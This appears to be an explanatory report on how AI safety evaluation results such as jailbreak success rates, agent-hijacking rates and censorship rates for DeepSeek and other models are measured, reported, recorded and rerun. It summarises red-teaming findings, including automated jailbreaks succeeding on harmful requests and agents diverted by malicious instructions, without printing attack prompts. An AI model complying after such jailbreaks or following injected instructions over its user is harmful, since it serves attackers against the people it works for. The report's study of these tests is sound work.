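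For example, suppose a paper cites the 80–90% figure as evidence that attackers can now operate on a much larger scale. If human labor limits the number of intrusions and AI takes over a share *s* of the work, the same number of people can carry out 1/(1 − *s*) times as many. That is five times as many at 80% and ten times as many at 90%, but less than twice as many at half those shares, 40–45%. A proposal to prepare for a tenfold increase in attacks therefore depends heavily on a percentage from one company about one operation. A proposal that developers should report such incidents to the government would still make sense if the share were half as large.

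When a statistic makes a model look safe, the writer should check whether the document's recommendation would still hold if the failure rate were twice as high. OpenAI's 91.5% refusal rate for GPT-6 Astra, for example, means that 8.5% of the jailbreak requests got through. The writer would double that to 17% and ask whether they would still recommend buying or approving the model.

Halving a number is a crude test because some numbers change far more than that. İlter's 17% fell to 0.14%, and the share of answers that R1 censored ranged from 85% to 2% depending on the prompts. A recommendation that would change if the number were halved shouldn't rest on an unverified number, though one that wouldn't change may still be wrong. Halving also doesn't help if the law would contain the number itself, for example by restricting any model with an attack success rate above 20%. A model that scores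 23% would fall below that threshold at half the rate, or with a different judge. A threshold like that needs results that independent teams have reproduced, and the law needs to define the safety test used to measure the rate.

For the invented Model X, a careless memo might read: "Research has shown that AI chatbots help criminals 23% of the time. The ministry should stop using them." After the four steps, it might read: "A research team reported in March that Model X helped with 46 of 200 criminal requests the team had written. Nobody has repeated the test. The ministry should test any chatbot with its own prompts before buying it." The second recommendation is cheaper and would still be sensible if the true rate were 11.5%. The ministry would also get its own figure from the tests.

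## Reporting a result so that others can quote it correctly

The ministry's memo about Model X was easy to correct because the research team had published its count and date. The people who first publish a number know more about the test than anyone who repeats it, and a few extra words from them can save later readers hours of tracing the number to its source. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government guidance document, tells evaluators to state what a test is for and to document its metrics, datasets and procedure. Other groups have turned this general advice into checklists.

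### What the checklists ask for

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form to accompany the results of any AI evaluation. The form records who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. Evaluators should also justify their choices, state their assumptions and limitations, and say what would make the result obsolete, such as further training of the model. The form mainly preserves the circumstances of a test. Without these, a reader of Model X's 23% can't tell whether the testers had two days or two months, or whether the developer was paying them.

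VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist that Gringras and Salahshoor propose for academic papers, is meant to stop a result about one model from being reported as a result about AI in general. Journals would reject a paper without review if it lacked any of three items: the exact model identifier, the kind of AI that the paper claims to describe, and whether the model's reasoning mode was on. A paper that tested only gpt-5.4-mini, for example, couldn't present its findings as the limits of the best AI available. An author could cover all three items in about two sentences. The separate VERSIO-AI specification instead requires the model version and the test date, and Gringras and Salahshoor haven't yet reconciled the two rules. An author can satisfy both by adding the test date to the three items.

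The most detailed checklist is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote after consulting 23 experts. It covers benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. On each of its 28 criteria, a report gets half a point for meeting the minimum and a full point for also giving further details. To meet the minimum for test size, a developer must give the number of questions and, if it used only part of a longer test, the original number and how it picked the questions. Every detail must be in the developer's own report to count, because many readers will never open the benchmark's original paper.

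| Field | Audit Cards | VERSIO-AI | STREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | What was in scope, such as the model alone or with added software | Exact identifier | Exact version |
| Prompts | Left to guidance on each type of test | Prompting strategy | Number of questions, their format, and one example with an answer |
| Attempts | Left to guidance on each type of test | Runs per question, with sampling settings | Number of runs |
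| Judge | Left to guidance on each type of test | No separate item | Who or what graded, how, and how well graders agreed |
| Uncertainty | Limitations, in words | No separate item | A measure of uncertainty |
| Evaluator's interests | Background, selection and payment | No separate item | No separate item |
| Access | Type of access, safeguards, computing power, time and money | Provider and access method | Safeguards active during the test |

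None of the three was written for attack success rates. STREAM excludes red teaming, VERSIO-AI is for papers about what models can do, and Audit Cards leaves most of the method to other guidance. Someone who publishes an attack success rate should therefore combine them and add the rule for counting a success over several tries. They should also report the judge's error rates for each system, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend.

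### Prompts that are too dangerous to publish

A developer can't publish a full set of questions about making weapons, and even harmless questions may lose their value once they end up in a model's training data. STREAM therefore requires only one example question, and the developer can black out sensitive parts such as the name of a pathogen.

For other sensitive details, McCaslin and colleagues suggest restricted access, in which the developer gives the details to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and prints a statement from that party in its report. This is a good solution if the statement specifies what the checker did. Readers can rely on the denominator, or correct it, if they are told that "an institute read all 200 prompts and judged that 190 of them were requests for something harmful", while "an institute has seen our prompts" is nearly worthless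 to them. The statement should also disclose who chose the checker.

Secrecy is no excuse for leaving out the number of prompts, the number of tries or the judge. These details seldom help an attacker.

### How much evaluators disclose now

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports that developers and outside testers published between 2023 and 2025. They scored each part of their form from 0 to 2, and the average was 0.86. Reports scored highest for describing their limitations (1.30) and what they had tested (1.25), and lowest for describing access and resources (0.35) and how evaluators were selected and paid (0.15). No report got full marks in either of the two lowest-scoring categories. Only three disclosed anything about selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and those disclosures were mostly about the people who took the test to provide a human comparison group.

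Few rules call for better reporting from evaluators. Of 21 laws, standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues examined, eight called for reports to disclose this kind of information about the evaluators, and two for details of access and resources.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It counted 23 criteria instead of STREAM's 28, probably because some of the 28 are alternatives, such as human or automatic grading. For 16 of the 23, at least one report met the minimum for at least one test, and for eight of those 16, at least one report earned full credit. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question.

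Scores for individual tests were much lower than this composite. OpenAI's report met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google's at most 5 of 19. The companies could improve just by copying each other. For example, on a virology test that all three used, Google reported confidence intervals but no human scores, and the other two did the opposite.

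On that virology test, OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggests no progress. Each question asked the model to pick one correct answer. The test's creators later recommended a harder format, in which the model has to pick every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI hid nothing, since it had named the format it used and the recommendation didn't exist yet. But a sentence warning that the easier format might not separate strong models would have kept readers from drawing the wrong conclusion.

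Reed and colleagues run into the same difficulty themselves. To show the value of human scores, they add them to Google's chart, but on the virology test the people answered in the harder format and the model in the easier one. They note this in the caption, but anyone who copies the chart without its caption will exaggerate the model's lead.

Disclosure is even rarer in academic papers. Gringras and Salahshoor found that 36 of 3,052 papers (1.2%) disclosed every setting that applied to the model they tested. The share rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026. Most papers (72%) described their prompting strategy, but only 5.6% of those that tested a model able to use tools disclosed whether it had used them. Only 23 of the 1,044 abstracts that covered a model with a reasoning mode stated whether that mode was on.

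In each of these studies, some or all of the people who proposed the checklist also did the scoring. Reed and colleagues deliberately picked three of the most detailed reports available, so other companies' reports were probably worse at the time. Since the reports and papers appeared before the checklists, the scores can't show whether a checklist improves anything.

### Full marks for a flattering test

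A company can follow a checklist perfectly and still choose a test that its model will pass, as McCaslin and colleagues concede. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a report can comply even if the test is badly flawed, provided it gives outsiders enough information to find the flaws.

That reply is fair for flaws in the published test, because an example question and a human score will often show that a test was too easy. But readers still wouldn't know if the company had run five tests and published the most flattering one.

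A developer can commit in advance to how it will interpret a score. For example, it might register with an outside body, before testing, that a score below 60% on laboratory questions would count as strong evidence that its model lacks expert skill. It then can't change that threshold after seeing the score. STREAM gives full credit only if the report states whether the developer set such thresholds before or after the test. Under the checklist in *Evaluation Cards*, by Reuel and colleagues, evaluators should register their design even earlier, before they build the test. None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues studied stated what combination of results would have changed its conclusions.

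A company could register five tests and report only one, so registration works only if the register is public and the company has to report the result of every registered test. Until both conditions are met, anyone publishing an attack success rate can at least list every model and attack they tried, including the attacks that failed. Readers can't verify the list, but omitting something from a list presented as complete would be a lie, and most people are more reluctant to lie than to leave results out of a table.

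### Whether caveats survive repetition

Readers may skip all of this disclosure. Staufer and colleagues interviewed experts who said that policymakers often read evaluation reports only at a high level. For everyone else, it matters whether a caveat gets into the sentences that other people copy. The best evidence on this comes from health news.

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the journal papers behind them and with 668 news stories. They counted a claim as exaggerated if it went further than the paper, for example by describing a correlation as a cause. Between 33% and 40% of the relevant releases exaggerated, depending on the type of claim. When a release turned a correlation into a cause, 81% of the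 news stories did too, compared with 18% when the release did not. The corresponding figures were 58% and 17% for exaggerated health advice, and 86% and 10% for exaggerated conclusions about humans from animal or cell research.

Much of the exaggeration that people blame on journalists was already in the press releases universities sent them. Exaggerating didn't clearly win the universities more coverage, either. Of the releases that overstated a causal claim, 57% led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

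Caveats followed a similar pattern. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) added 534 press releases from scientific journals to the earlier set. When a release included a caveat about cause and effect, 46% of the news stories had one, compared with 10% when it didn't. Many press officers had feared that far fewer stories would keep the caveat.

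Both studies were observational, so something other than the wording of the press releases could explain the wording of the news. Careful press offices might attract careful journalists, for example. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, therefore ran a randomized trial with nine British press offices. The researchers suggested changes to 312 press releases shortly before the offices issued them. Depending on the group, they matched the headline and main claims to the strength of the evidence, added a statement about whether the study could show cause and effect, did both, or only replaced an irrelevant word with a synonym. The offices could reject the suggestions. The team then coded 2,257 news items without knowing which group each release had been in.

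The randomized comparison found small effects. Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of news items when the researchers had tried to change the claims and in 52% when they hadn't. Statements about cause and effect appeared in 15% of items compared with 10%, a difference that may be due to chance. The trial was a weak test because many offices had already started writing cautiously and others rejected the suggestions. About 40% of releases in the groups meant to get a statement had one, as did 17% of the rest.

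When Adams and colleagues instead compared releases by their actual content, the differences were large. About 20% of news items included a statement about cause and effect when the release had one, compared with under 1% when it didn't. News headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time when the release's headline did, and 32% when it didn't. These comparisons lose the benefit of randomization, but journalists read press releases, and it is hard to see where else most of those statements would have come from. Caution again did not detectably reduce coverage, which was 55% both with and without the suggested changes to claims.

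Press offices can change their habits, too. According to *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, the share of relevant releases that overstated causation fell from 28% in 2014 to 13% in 2015, after the earlier study of health news was widely publicized. The uncertainty ranges for the two years overlap, and something other than the publicity may have caused the drop.

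The general mechanism probably applies to AI too, since technology reporters also work quickly from other people's text. The House committee's press release on DeepSeek and Cisco's post on R1 both fit the pattern.

Other parts of the health research apply less well to AI. The studies measured advice and causal language, but didn't count how often denominators or test conditions were left out. They also used a peer-reviewed paper as the baseline, whereas a company's blog post may be the only account of an AI test and may already exaggerate. Sumner's team also warned that journalists might start ignoring caveats if every press release had one.

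The studies also measure only the first repetition, while AI statistics often pass through several. If each of three writers in a row had a 46% chance of keeping a caveat, it would reach the last reader about 10% of the time. With a 20% chance, it would do so less than 1% of the time. Real writers differ and some go back to the source, so this is only a rough guide. It does suggest that essential information is safer in the same sentence as the number than in a separate caveat, because a writer would have to edit the sentence to remove it. None of these studies tested that directly.

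### Rewriting "100% attack success rate"

Cisco's headline result for DeepSeek R1, a 100% attack success rate on 50 HarmBench prompts, is accurate but easy to misread. This sentence is safer to quote alone:

"Cisco, which sells AI security products, and the University of Pennsylvania reported in January 2025 that an automated jailbreaking program got DeepSeek's R1 model to comply at least once with each of 50 harmful requests drawn at random from the HarmBench benchmark."

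The full statement of a result is long, and an editor will want to cut it. A phrase can go unless removing it could lead a sensible reader to believe something false.

| Phrase | What a reader might believe without it |
|---|---|
| "which sells AI security products" | The testers had nothing to gain |
| "reported" | Somebody else has confirmed the result |
| "in January 2025" | The result describes a current model |
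| "an automated jailbreaking program" | R1 helps anyone who simply asks |
| "R1 model" | The result covers DeepSeek's app and all its models |
| "at least once" | R1 gave in on every try |
| "each of 50 harmful requests" | The result covers harmful requests in general |
| "drawn at random from the HarmBench benchmark" | The testers may have picked the 50 that worked |

If the statement has to be shortened, the last phrase should be cut first. Without it, readers still have a reason to be suspicious and haven't been told anything untrue. The statement deliberately omits the percentage because "100%" sounds like a property of the model, while "each of 50" reminds readers that the result comes from a test that stopped at 50.

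"At least once" is temporary wording, used because Cisco's post gives no limit on tries. Cisco should replace it with the actual limit, such as "within 20 tries", because a model whose safeguards fail on the first try is a different problem from one whose safeguards fail on the twentieth.

Everything else can move to a footnote:

"HarmBench has 400 requests, and the 95% interval for the full set is 93% to 100%. We set the temperature to 0, detected refusals automatically and had people verify the jailbreaks. We tested the model, not DeepSeek's app. We did not check whether the answers were correct."

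The last sentence of the footnote is a guess about what Cisco would have to admit, because Cisco describes the answers in its post only as affirmative. If the team did check the answers, it should say so in that sentence.

The other models' scores could go in the footnote if the post were only about R1, but Cisco wrote that R1 contrasted starkly with its rivals. A comparison in the text needs its numbers beside it: "On the same 50 requests, the program succeeded 48 times against Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 13 times against OpenAI's o1-preview." Giving only the o1-preview score would be accurate but would mislead almost every reader, because it leaves out how often the program succeeded against Llama.

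A headline has no room for most of this, and at a newspaper someone other than the reporter usually writes the headline. The publisher of the result can still suggest a decent headline, such as "Program jailbreaks DeepSeek R1 on 50 of 50 test requests". It should use the same sentence in the abstract, the blog post and the press release, so that it matters less which one a journalist opens.

Extra reporting takes time away from testing, and Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that it is a burden on small organizations. But McCaslin and colleagues say that a few sentences are enough for many of STREAM's criteria, and they provide a three-page template that they hope will save evaluators time. The sentence and footnote above should take well under an hour to write, because they contain almost nothing that the testers didn't already know.

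The real expense is new work, such as paying people to label hundreds of answers so that the team can estimate the judge's error rates. A team that can't afford this can write "We did not measure the judge's error rate" and explain why. Similarly, Staufer and colleagues' scoring gives a report full marks on outside review if it states that it had none and justifies this.

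## Keeping claims linked to their evidence and testing them again

Even a carefully worded result goes out of date, and someone will eventually shorten it. A separate public record of the test lets readers look up what the shorter version left out and gives the tester a place to post a correction. Some record systems already hold AI results. Others come from academic publishing or biology, and AI testers don't seem to use them much.

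### Shared databases of test results

The EvalEval Coalition is a group of researchers from many universities, companies and nonprofits. According to the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*, its Every Eval Ever project launched in February 2026. The project has a common format for test results and a public database of them. By 4 May 2026, the database held more than 200,000 results covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, as Batzner and colleagues report. A result gets into it as follows:

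1. A contributor exports the log of a test or copies a result from a paper or leaderboard. Converters translate logs from three widely used testing programs automatically.
2. The contributor submits one file for each run. It states who ran the test, which model they used and how they reached it, the settings, and what the score means. An optional second file holds the individual prompts and answers.
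3. Software checks that the required fields are present and have the right type. It can't check whether they are true.
4. The maintainers accept the file, and from then on nobody can edit it. Corrections and retractions are explicit, so readers can still see what the original record contained.
5. The contributor can also send the score to Hugging Face, which shows it on the model's page with a link back to the full record.

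If two testers get different results, the database keeps both. For example, it includes both MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B, along with the details that explain the difference.

The format accepts incomplete records because a stricter rule would have excluded most existing results, and many records therefore contain little detail. Averaged over the 31 reporting formats in the database, only 23% of results include the temperature setting and 27% name the platform that ran the model. When each result is counted equally, the platform is missing from 98%, presumably because the largest sources leave it out. The database also covers a few companies far better than the rest, with five accounting for 23 of the 24 most frequently tested systems.

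*Evaluation Cards*, the coalition's public website, combines these records with descriptions of the benchmarks. It shows undisclosed fields next to disclosed ones, and each record has a link for reporting corrections to the EvalEval Coalition. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test.

### Test logs and version identifiers

Researchers can use logs of individual answers to find out why two runs of the same benchmark produced different scores. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 benchmarks on three models and compared the answers one by one with official records from HELM, a testing project at Stanford. On one reasoning benchmark, the official answers from a model called Pythia were blank and had scored zero, while the new run produced real answers with low scores. From the scores alone, Pythia would have looked like a weak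 model. On another benchmark, the two runs had used different examples from the same dataset, which would have looked like chance variation.

OpenEval, a separate archive, holds over 225,000 test questions and 8 million responses from 64 benchmarks. Safety test logs are harder to release because a successful jailbreak may contain instructions that nobody should publish.

A log also needs to identify the exact version of the model and dataset. Hugging Face gives every saved change to a model or dataset its own identifier, which anyone can use to download that version. If Promptfoo and later researchers had quoted the identifier for Promptfoo's DeepSeek prompts, readers would know whether the list ever had 1,156 entries or always had 1,360.

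Companies that keep their models private offer dated names instead, such as gpt-4-0613. Readers have to trust that nothing behind the name has changed. *Evaluation Cards* matches different names for one model. Reuel and colleagues give the example of "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". This makes results easier to find, but the undated names may have referred to different versions at different times, so writers should quote the name the tester used.

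### Correction notices

Academic publishers track corrections with Crossmark, a system run by Crossref, which registers DOIs for most journals and many conferences. A publisher puts a Crossmark button on each paper. When the publisher corrects or retracts the paper, it publishes a notice with a separate DOI and tells Crossref which paper the notice changes. Anyone who then clicks the button, even in a copy saved years earlier, sees the notice. Crossref also owns the Retraction Watch database of retracted papers, which is free to download. Reference software such as Zotero uses the database to warn people about papers in their libraries.

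Few AI safety statistics benefit from Crossmark. Company blog posts and system cards usually have no DOI, and arXiv registers its DOIs with a different organization, so İlter's withdrawal of the 17% figure wouldn't trigger a Crossmark notice. The notices also depend on the publisher filing them, and they apply to a whole paper, which doesn't help a reader check whether one number in it is still valid.

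Government pages can be even vaguer about revisions. NIST marks its page on the DeepSeek evaluation as updated on 20 November 2025 without describing the change. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July 2026 but gives the developer's market value as of 17 July, so somebody probably edited it after 8 July. These changes may be trivial, but a reader who quoted the earlier versions has no way to tell.

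### Attaching a source to a single claim

PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, describes where information came from in a form that software can read. Its basic categories are things, such as a document or dataset; activities, such as a test; and the people or organizations responsible. Standard links join them. For the 85% figure, Promptfoo's post "was generated by" a test, which "used" 1,360 prompts and "was associated with" Promptfoo. The House committee's report "was derived from" the post, and the committee's press release "was derived from" the report. A program that followed these links back from five news articles would reach the same test each time, showing that the articles weren't five separate confirmations. But the links alone wouldn't show that the press release had changed the meaning.

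A nanopublication is a smaller package built around one claim. It has three parts:

- The assertion: "R1 gave answers without a reasoning section to 1,156 of Promptfoo's 1,360 prompts."
- Its provenance: Promptfoo ran the test in January 2025 and described it in a blog post.
- Publication information: who created the package, and when.

The package's web address includes a code calculated from its contents, so anyone can detect later tampering. To correct a claim, the publisher issues a new package that replaces the old one.

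Biologists have published millions of nanopublications, for example on links between genes and diseases, but for AI test results the format is still little more than a proposal. The same is largely true of PROV, although researchers have built tools that export machine learning experiments to it. Using either would take extra work and mostly benefit other people, whereas a contributor to Every Eval Ever at least gets a score displayed on Hugging Face.

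### A record for the 85% figure

The table gives the main entries for Promptfoo's test. Most have an equivalent in Every Eval Ever, and the rest could go in its space for additional details.

| Field | Entry | Later misstatement it would have exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Promptfoo, which sells AI testing software | Mintz and The Tribune credited the House committee |
| Model | DeepSeek R1, original version | The committee's report described "the DeepSeek chatbot" |
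| Access | OpenRouter; host not stated | Some readers took the figure as a test of DeepSeek's own app |
| Prompts | 1,360, chosen because China was likely to censor them | The press release applied the figure to all of DeepSeek's responses, and Taiwan News to content about Taiwan |
| What counted | An answer with no reasoning section | Wccftech described refusals, and Tech Policy Press added misinformation |
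| Result | 1,156 of 1,360 (85%) | The press release had "more than" 85%, and the Taipei Times "up to" |
| Date | January 2025 | IANS reused the figure in August 2026 |
| Comparison | No other model | Some readers assumed that American models answer nearly all such prompts |
| Independent reruns | None known | Five organizations appeared to have confirmed the figure |

Two more fields in Every Eval Ever would be useful here. One records whether the contributor produced a result or copied it from a document, so nobody would think a volunteer who entered the 85% from Promptfoo's post had rerun the test. The other records whether a lower score is better, which isn't obvious for refusals because a high rate is bad in a censorship test and good in a jailbreak test.

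A record only helps people who open it. The committee's staff had Promptfoo's post and cited it, but the press release left out the denominator. The record would have been more useful to Mintz or the Taipei Times, but only if the committee had put the link beside the number rather than in a footnote.

The same select committee is still publishing claims that need such a record. In November 2026, it issued a joint report on Chinese AI with the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). The foreword describes a test in which a new Chinese model built cyber exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, but identifies the evaluator only as "an American frontier AI developer". A record with an evaluator field would name the developer, so readers could find the test.

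### The CAISI evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation, the source of the 94% jailbreak figure, came eight months after the company tests of DeepSeek. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some built by CAISI with universities and other agencies. According to TechRepublic, CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from their downloadable files instead of using DeepSeek's own service.

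Besides the jailbreak result, NIST reported that AI agents based on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from a user's task. The jailbreak rates of 94% and 8% also differ by a factor of about 12, so the two findings are easy to mix up. The best American model solved "over 20% more tasks" than V3.1 in software engineering and cybersecurity. One American model, GPT-5-mini, cost 35% less on average for similar performance.

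Readers can partly check the capability results against a table CAISI published that December with its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model. GPT-5 beat DeepSeek V3.1 on all eight benchmarks, but V3.1 beat Opus 4 on three and gpt-oss on six. Gpt-oss was the only downloadable American model in the comparison, so V3.1 was often the stronger choice for a company that wanted to run a model on its own computers. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's summary that "American AI dominates" fits GPT-5 much better than it fits the other two American models.

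The table also shows that "over 20% more tasks" is ambiguous, because it could mean a relative difference or a difference in percentage points. On one software benchmark, the best American model scored 66.7% and V3.1 scored 54.8%, so the American model completed 22% more tasks, a gap of 12 percentage points. On the two cybersecurity benchmarks, the gap was at least 30 percentage points.

In its later GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested the American models through cloud services with the developers' filters on, but ran the Chinese models itself without such a service. If it did the same in 2025, part of the gap between 94% and 8% in the safeguard results may come from filters outside the models. The comparison is still right for a business that plans to host DeepSeek itself, but it may be wrong for someone using DeepSeek's app.

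CAISI's evaluation wasn't a rerun of either well-known company test:

| Test | Model | Prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo, January 2025 | R1 | 1,360 on subjects sensitive in China | 85% of answers had no reasoning section |
| Cisco, January 2025 | R1 | 50 from HarmBench, with an automated jailbreaking program | 100% succeeded at least once |
| CAISI, September 2025 | R1-0528 | Overtly malicious requests, with a common jailbreak | 94% got a response |
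| CAISI, September 2025 | DeepSeek models | Politically sensitive questions | Four times as many misleading CCP narratives as American models |

The evaluation supports Cisco's general conclusion that DeepSeek's models were easy to jailbreak, but it neither confirms nor refutes the 100% figure. It is even less relevant to the 85% figure, because it looked for propaganda rather than refusals. *Analysis of LLM Bias*, an academic study by Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), also looked for propaganda. It put 1,200 questions, each in three language versions, to R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high, producing 7,200 answers.

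These results are easy to confuse because both are described as measuring "censorship". The "censorship rates" in CAISI's Kimi evaluation were the average share of CCP talking points that a model's answers agreed with. R1-0528 scored about 26% in Chinese. Someone comparing this with Promptfoo's 85% might conclude that DeepSeek's censorship had fallen by more than two-thirds in a few months. CAISI warned that the scores weren't directly comparable even with its own September results, because it had since enlarged the set of questions.

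CAISI's next DeepSeek evaluation, of V4 Pro in May 2026, covered only capabilities and cost, so it can't update the 94%. It reversed the earlier finding on price. V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI also found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old, whereas on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, it had matched models that were two months old. CAISI's result is more believable because it committed to its benchmarks in advance, though some of its tests are private.

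### Why exact repetition is hard

An exact rerun needs the same model, prompts, settings and judge, but a model hosted by a company can suddenly become unavailable. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers after the US government imposed export controls on them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*).

A model can also change while keeping the same name. After the May 2025 update, R1 answered sensitive questions with more political slogans, according to China Media Project (2025). Someone who tested "R1" in DeepSeek's app that summer would have been testing a different model from the one Promptfoo tested.

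Downloadable models are much better for reruns, but not everyone has the hardware to run them. When China Media Project tested R1 on its own computers, it had to use a smaller version because the full model was too large. Using a smaller version could invalidate a rerun of the 85% figure, since Naseh and colleagues found that the smaller versions hardly censored anything.

Even with the right files, small choices in how a test is run can change the scores. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics problems, it used a custom prompt from Z.ai, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without that prompt.

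Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that in July 2026 NIST launched a platform that grades models on data nobody else has. Keeping the data private stops developers from training on the questions, but it also stops outsiders from repeating the test. A second institution with access could rerun it. That month, the British and American testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, released their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a joint assessment, each agency can catch the other's mistakes, but the assessment counts as a replication only if each agency ran the tests separately.

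Anyone planning a rerun should decide beforehand how close the two results have to be. For two runs of *n* prompts with a failure rate near *p*, chance alone would seldom produce a difference larger than

1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For Promptfoo's test, *p* is 0.85 and *n* is 1,360, so the limit is about 2.7 percentage points. The real limit is lower, because both runs would use the same prompts and R1 would answer many of them the same way each time. If a rerun gave 80%, something other than chance must have caused the drop, such as a change in the host, the settings or the model.

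When the old model is no longer available, running the old prompts on its successor is still worthwhile. The result shows whether the original warning applies to the product people use now, though not whether the original number was right.

### Upkeep, money and the testers' interests

A number can have a complete record and still be false. For example, the 17% figure that İlter later withdrew could have had a complete record on the day it appeared.

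Labels can make this worse. The EvalEval Coalition offers a "verified" checkmark to organizations that submit results through their own Hugging Face accounts. The mark confirms only who submitted the number, so a developer's untested claim could receive it, and many readers will think somebody has checked the number itself.

Databases also need people to maintain them. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning the tests in Every Eval Ever would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, which is a good reason to keep the results. They also point out that everyone benefits from such a database, but no single organization has enough reason to pay for it. Much of the work depends on volunteers, and the format is still changing. In the EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*, which covers version 0.2.2, one reviewer asked how to record a system that passes requests between several models and was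 told that support would come later. Such systems are already common, so their records will have gaps for now.

Government testers have steadier funding, but they have interests too. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models, and the center has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among its duties opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and working toward "U.S. dominance" of international standards. These duties give CAISSI a reason to prefer results that make American models look good.

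In November 2026, the Associated Press reported that the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. PBS News carried the story as *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) added that the center had no permanent leader and "has stopped publishing its research". The claim about publishing is too broad, because NIST lists several newer publications, including one on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August, and draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people carry out harmful tasks.

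A narrower version of the claim may be true. Hsiao (2026) reported in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relying on another outlet's unnamed sources, that the administration told the center in June to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. NIST has since listed three model assessments, all of Chinese models (GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3). If the center tests American models but publishes only on Chinese ones, the public record will be lopsided even if every number in it is correct.

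Outsiders can't easily judge how the government tests American models, either. It finished a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but hadn't released it by September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. It later declined to give key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

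CAISI's individual numbers look more trustworthy than its choice of what to publish. It reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was usually cheaper than its closest American rival, and that none of the publicly available attacks it tried hijacked GLM-5.2. An agency skewing its results to favor American companies would probably have left out both findings.
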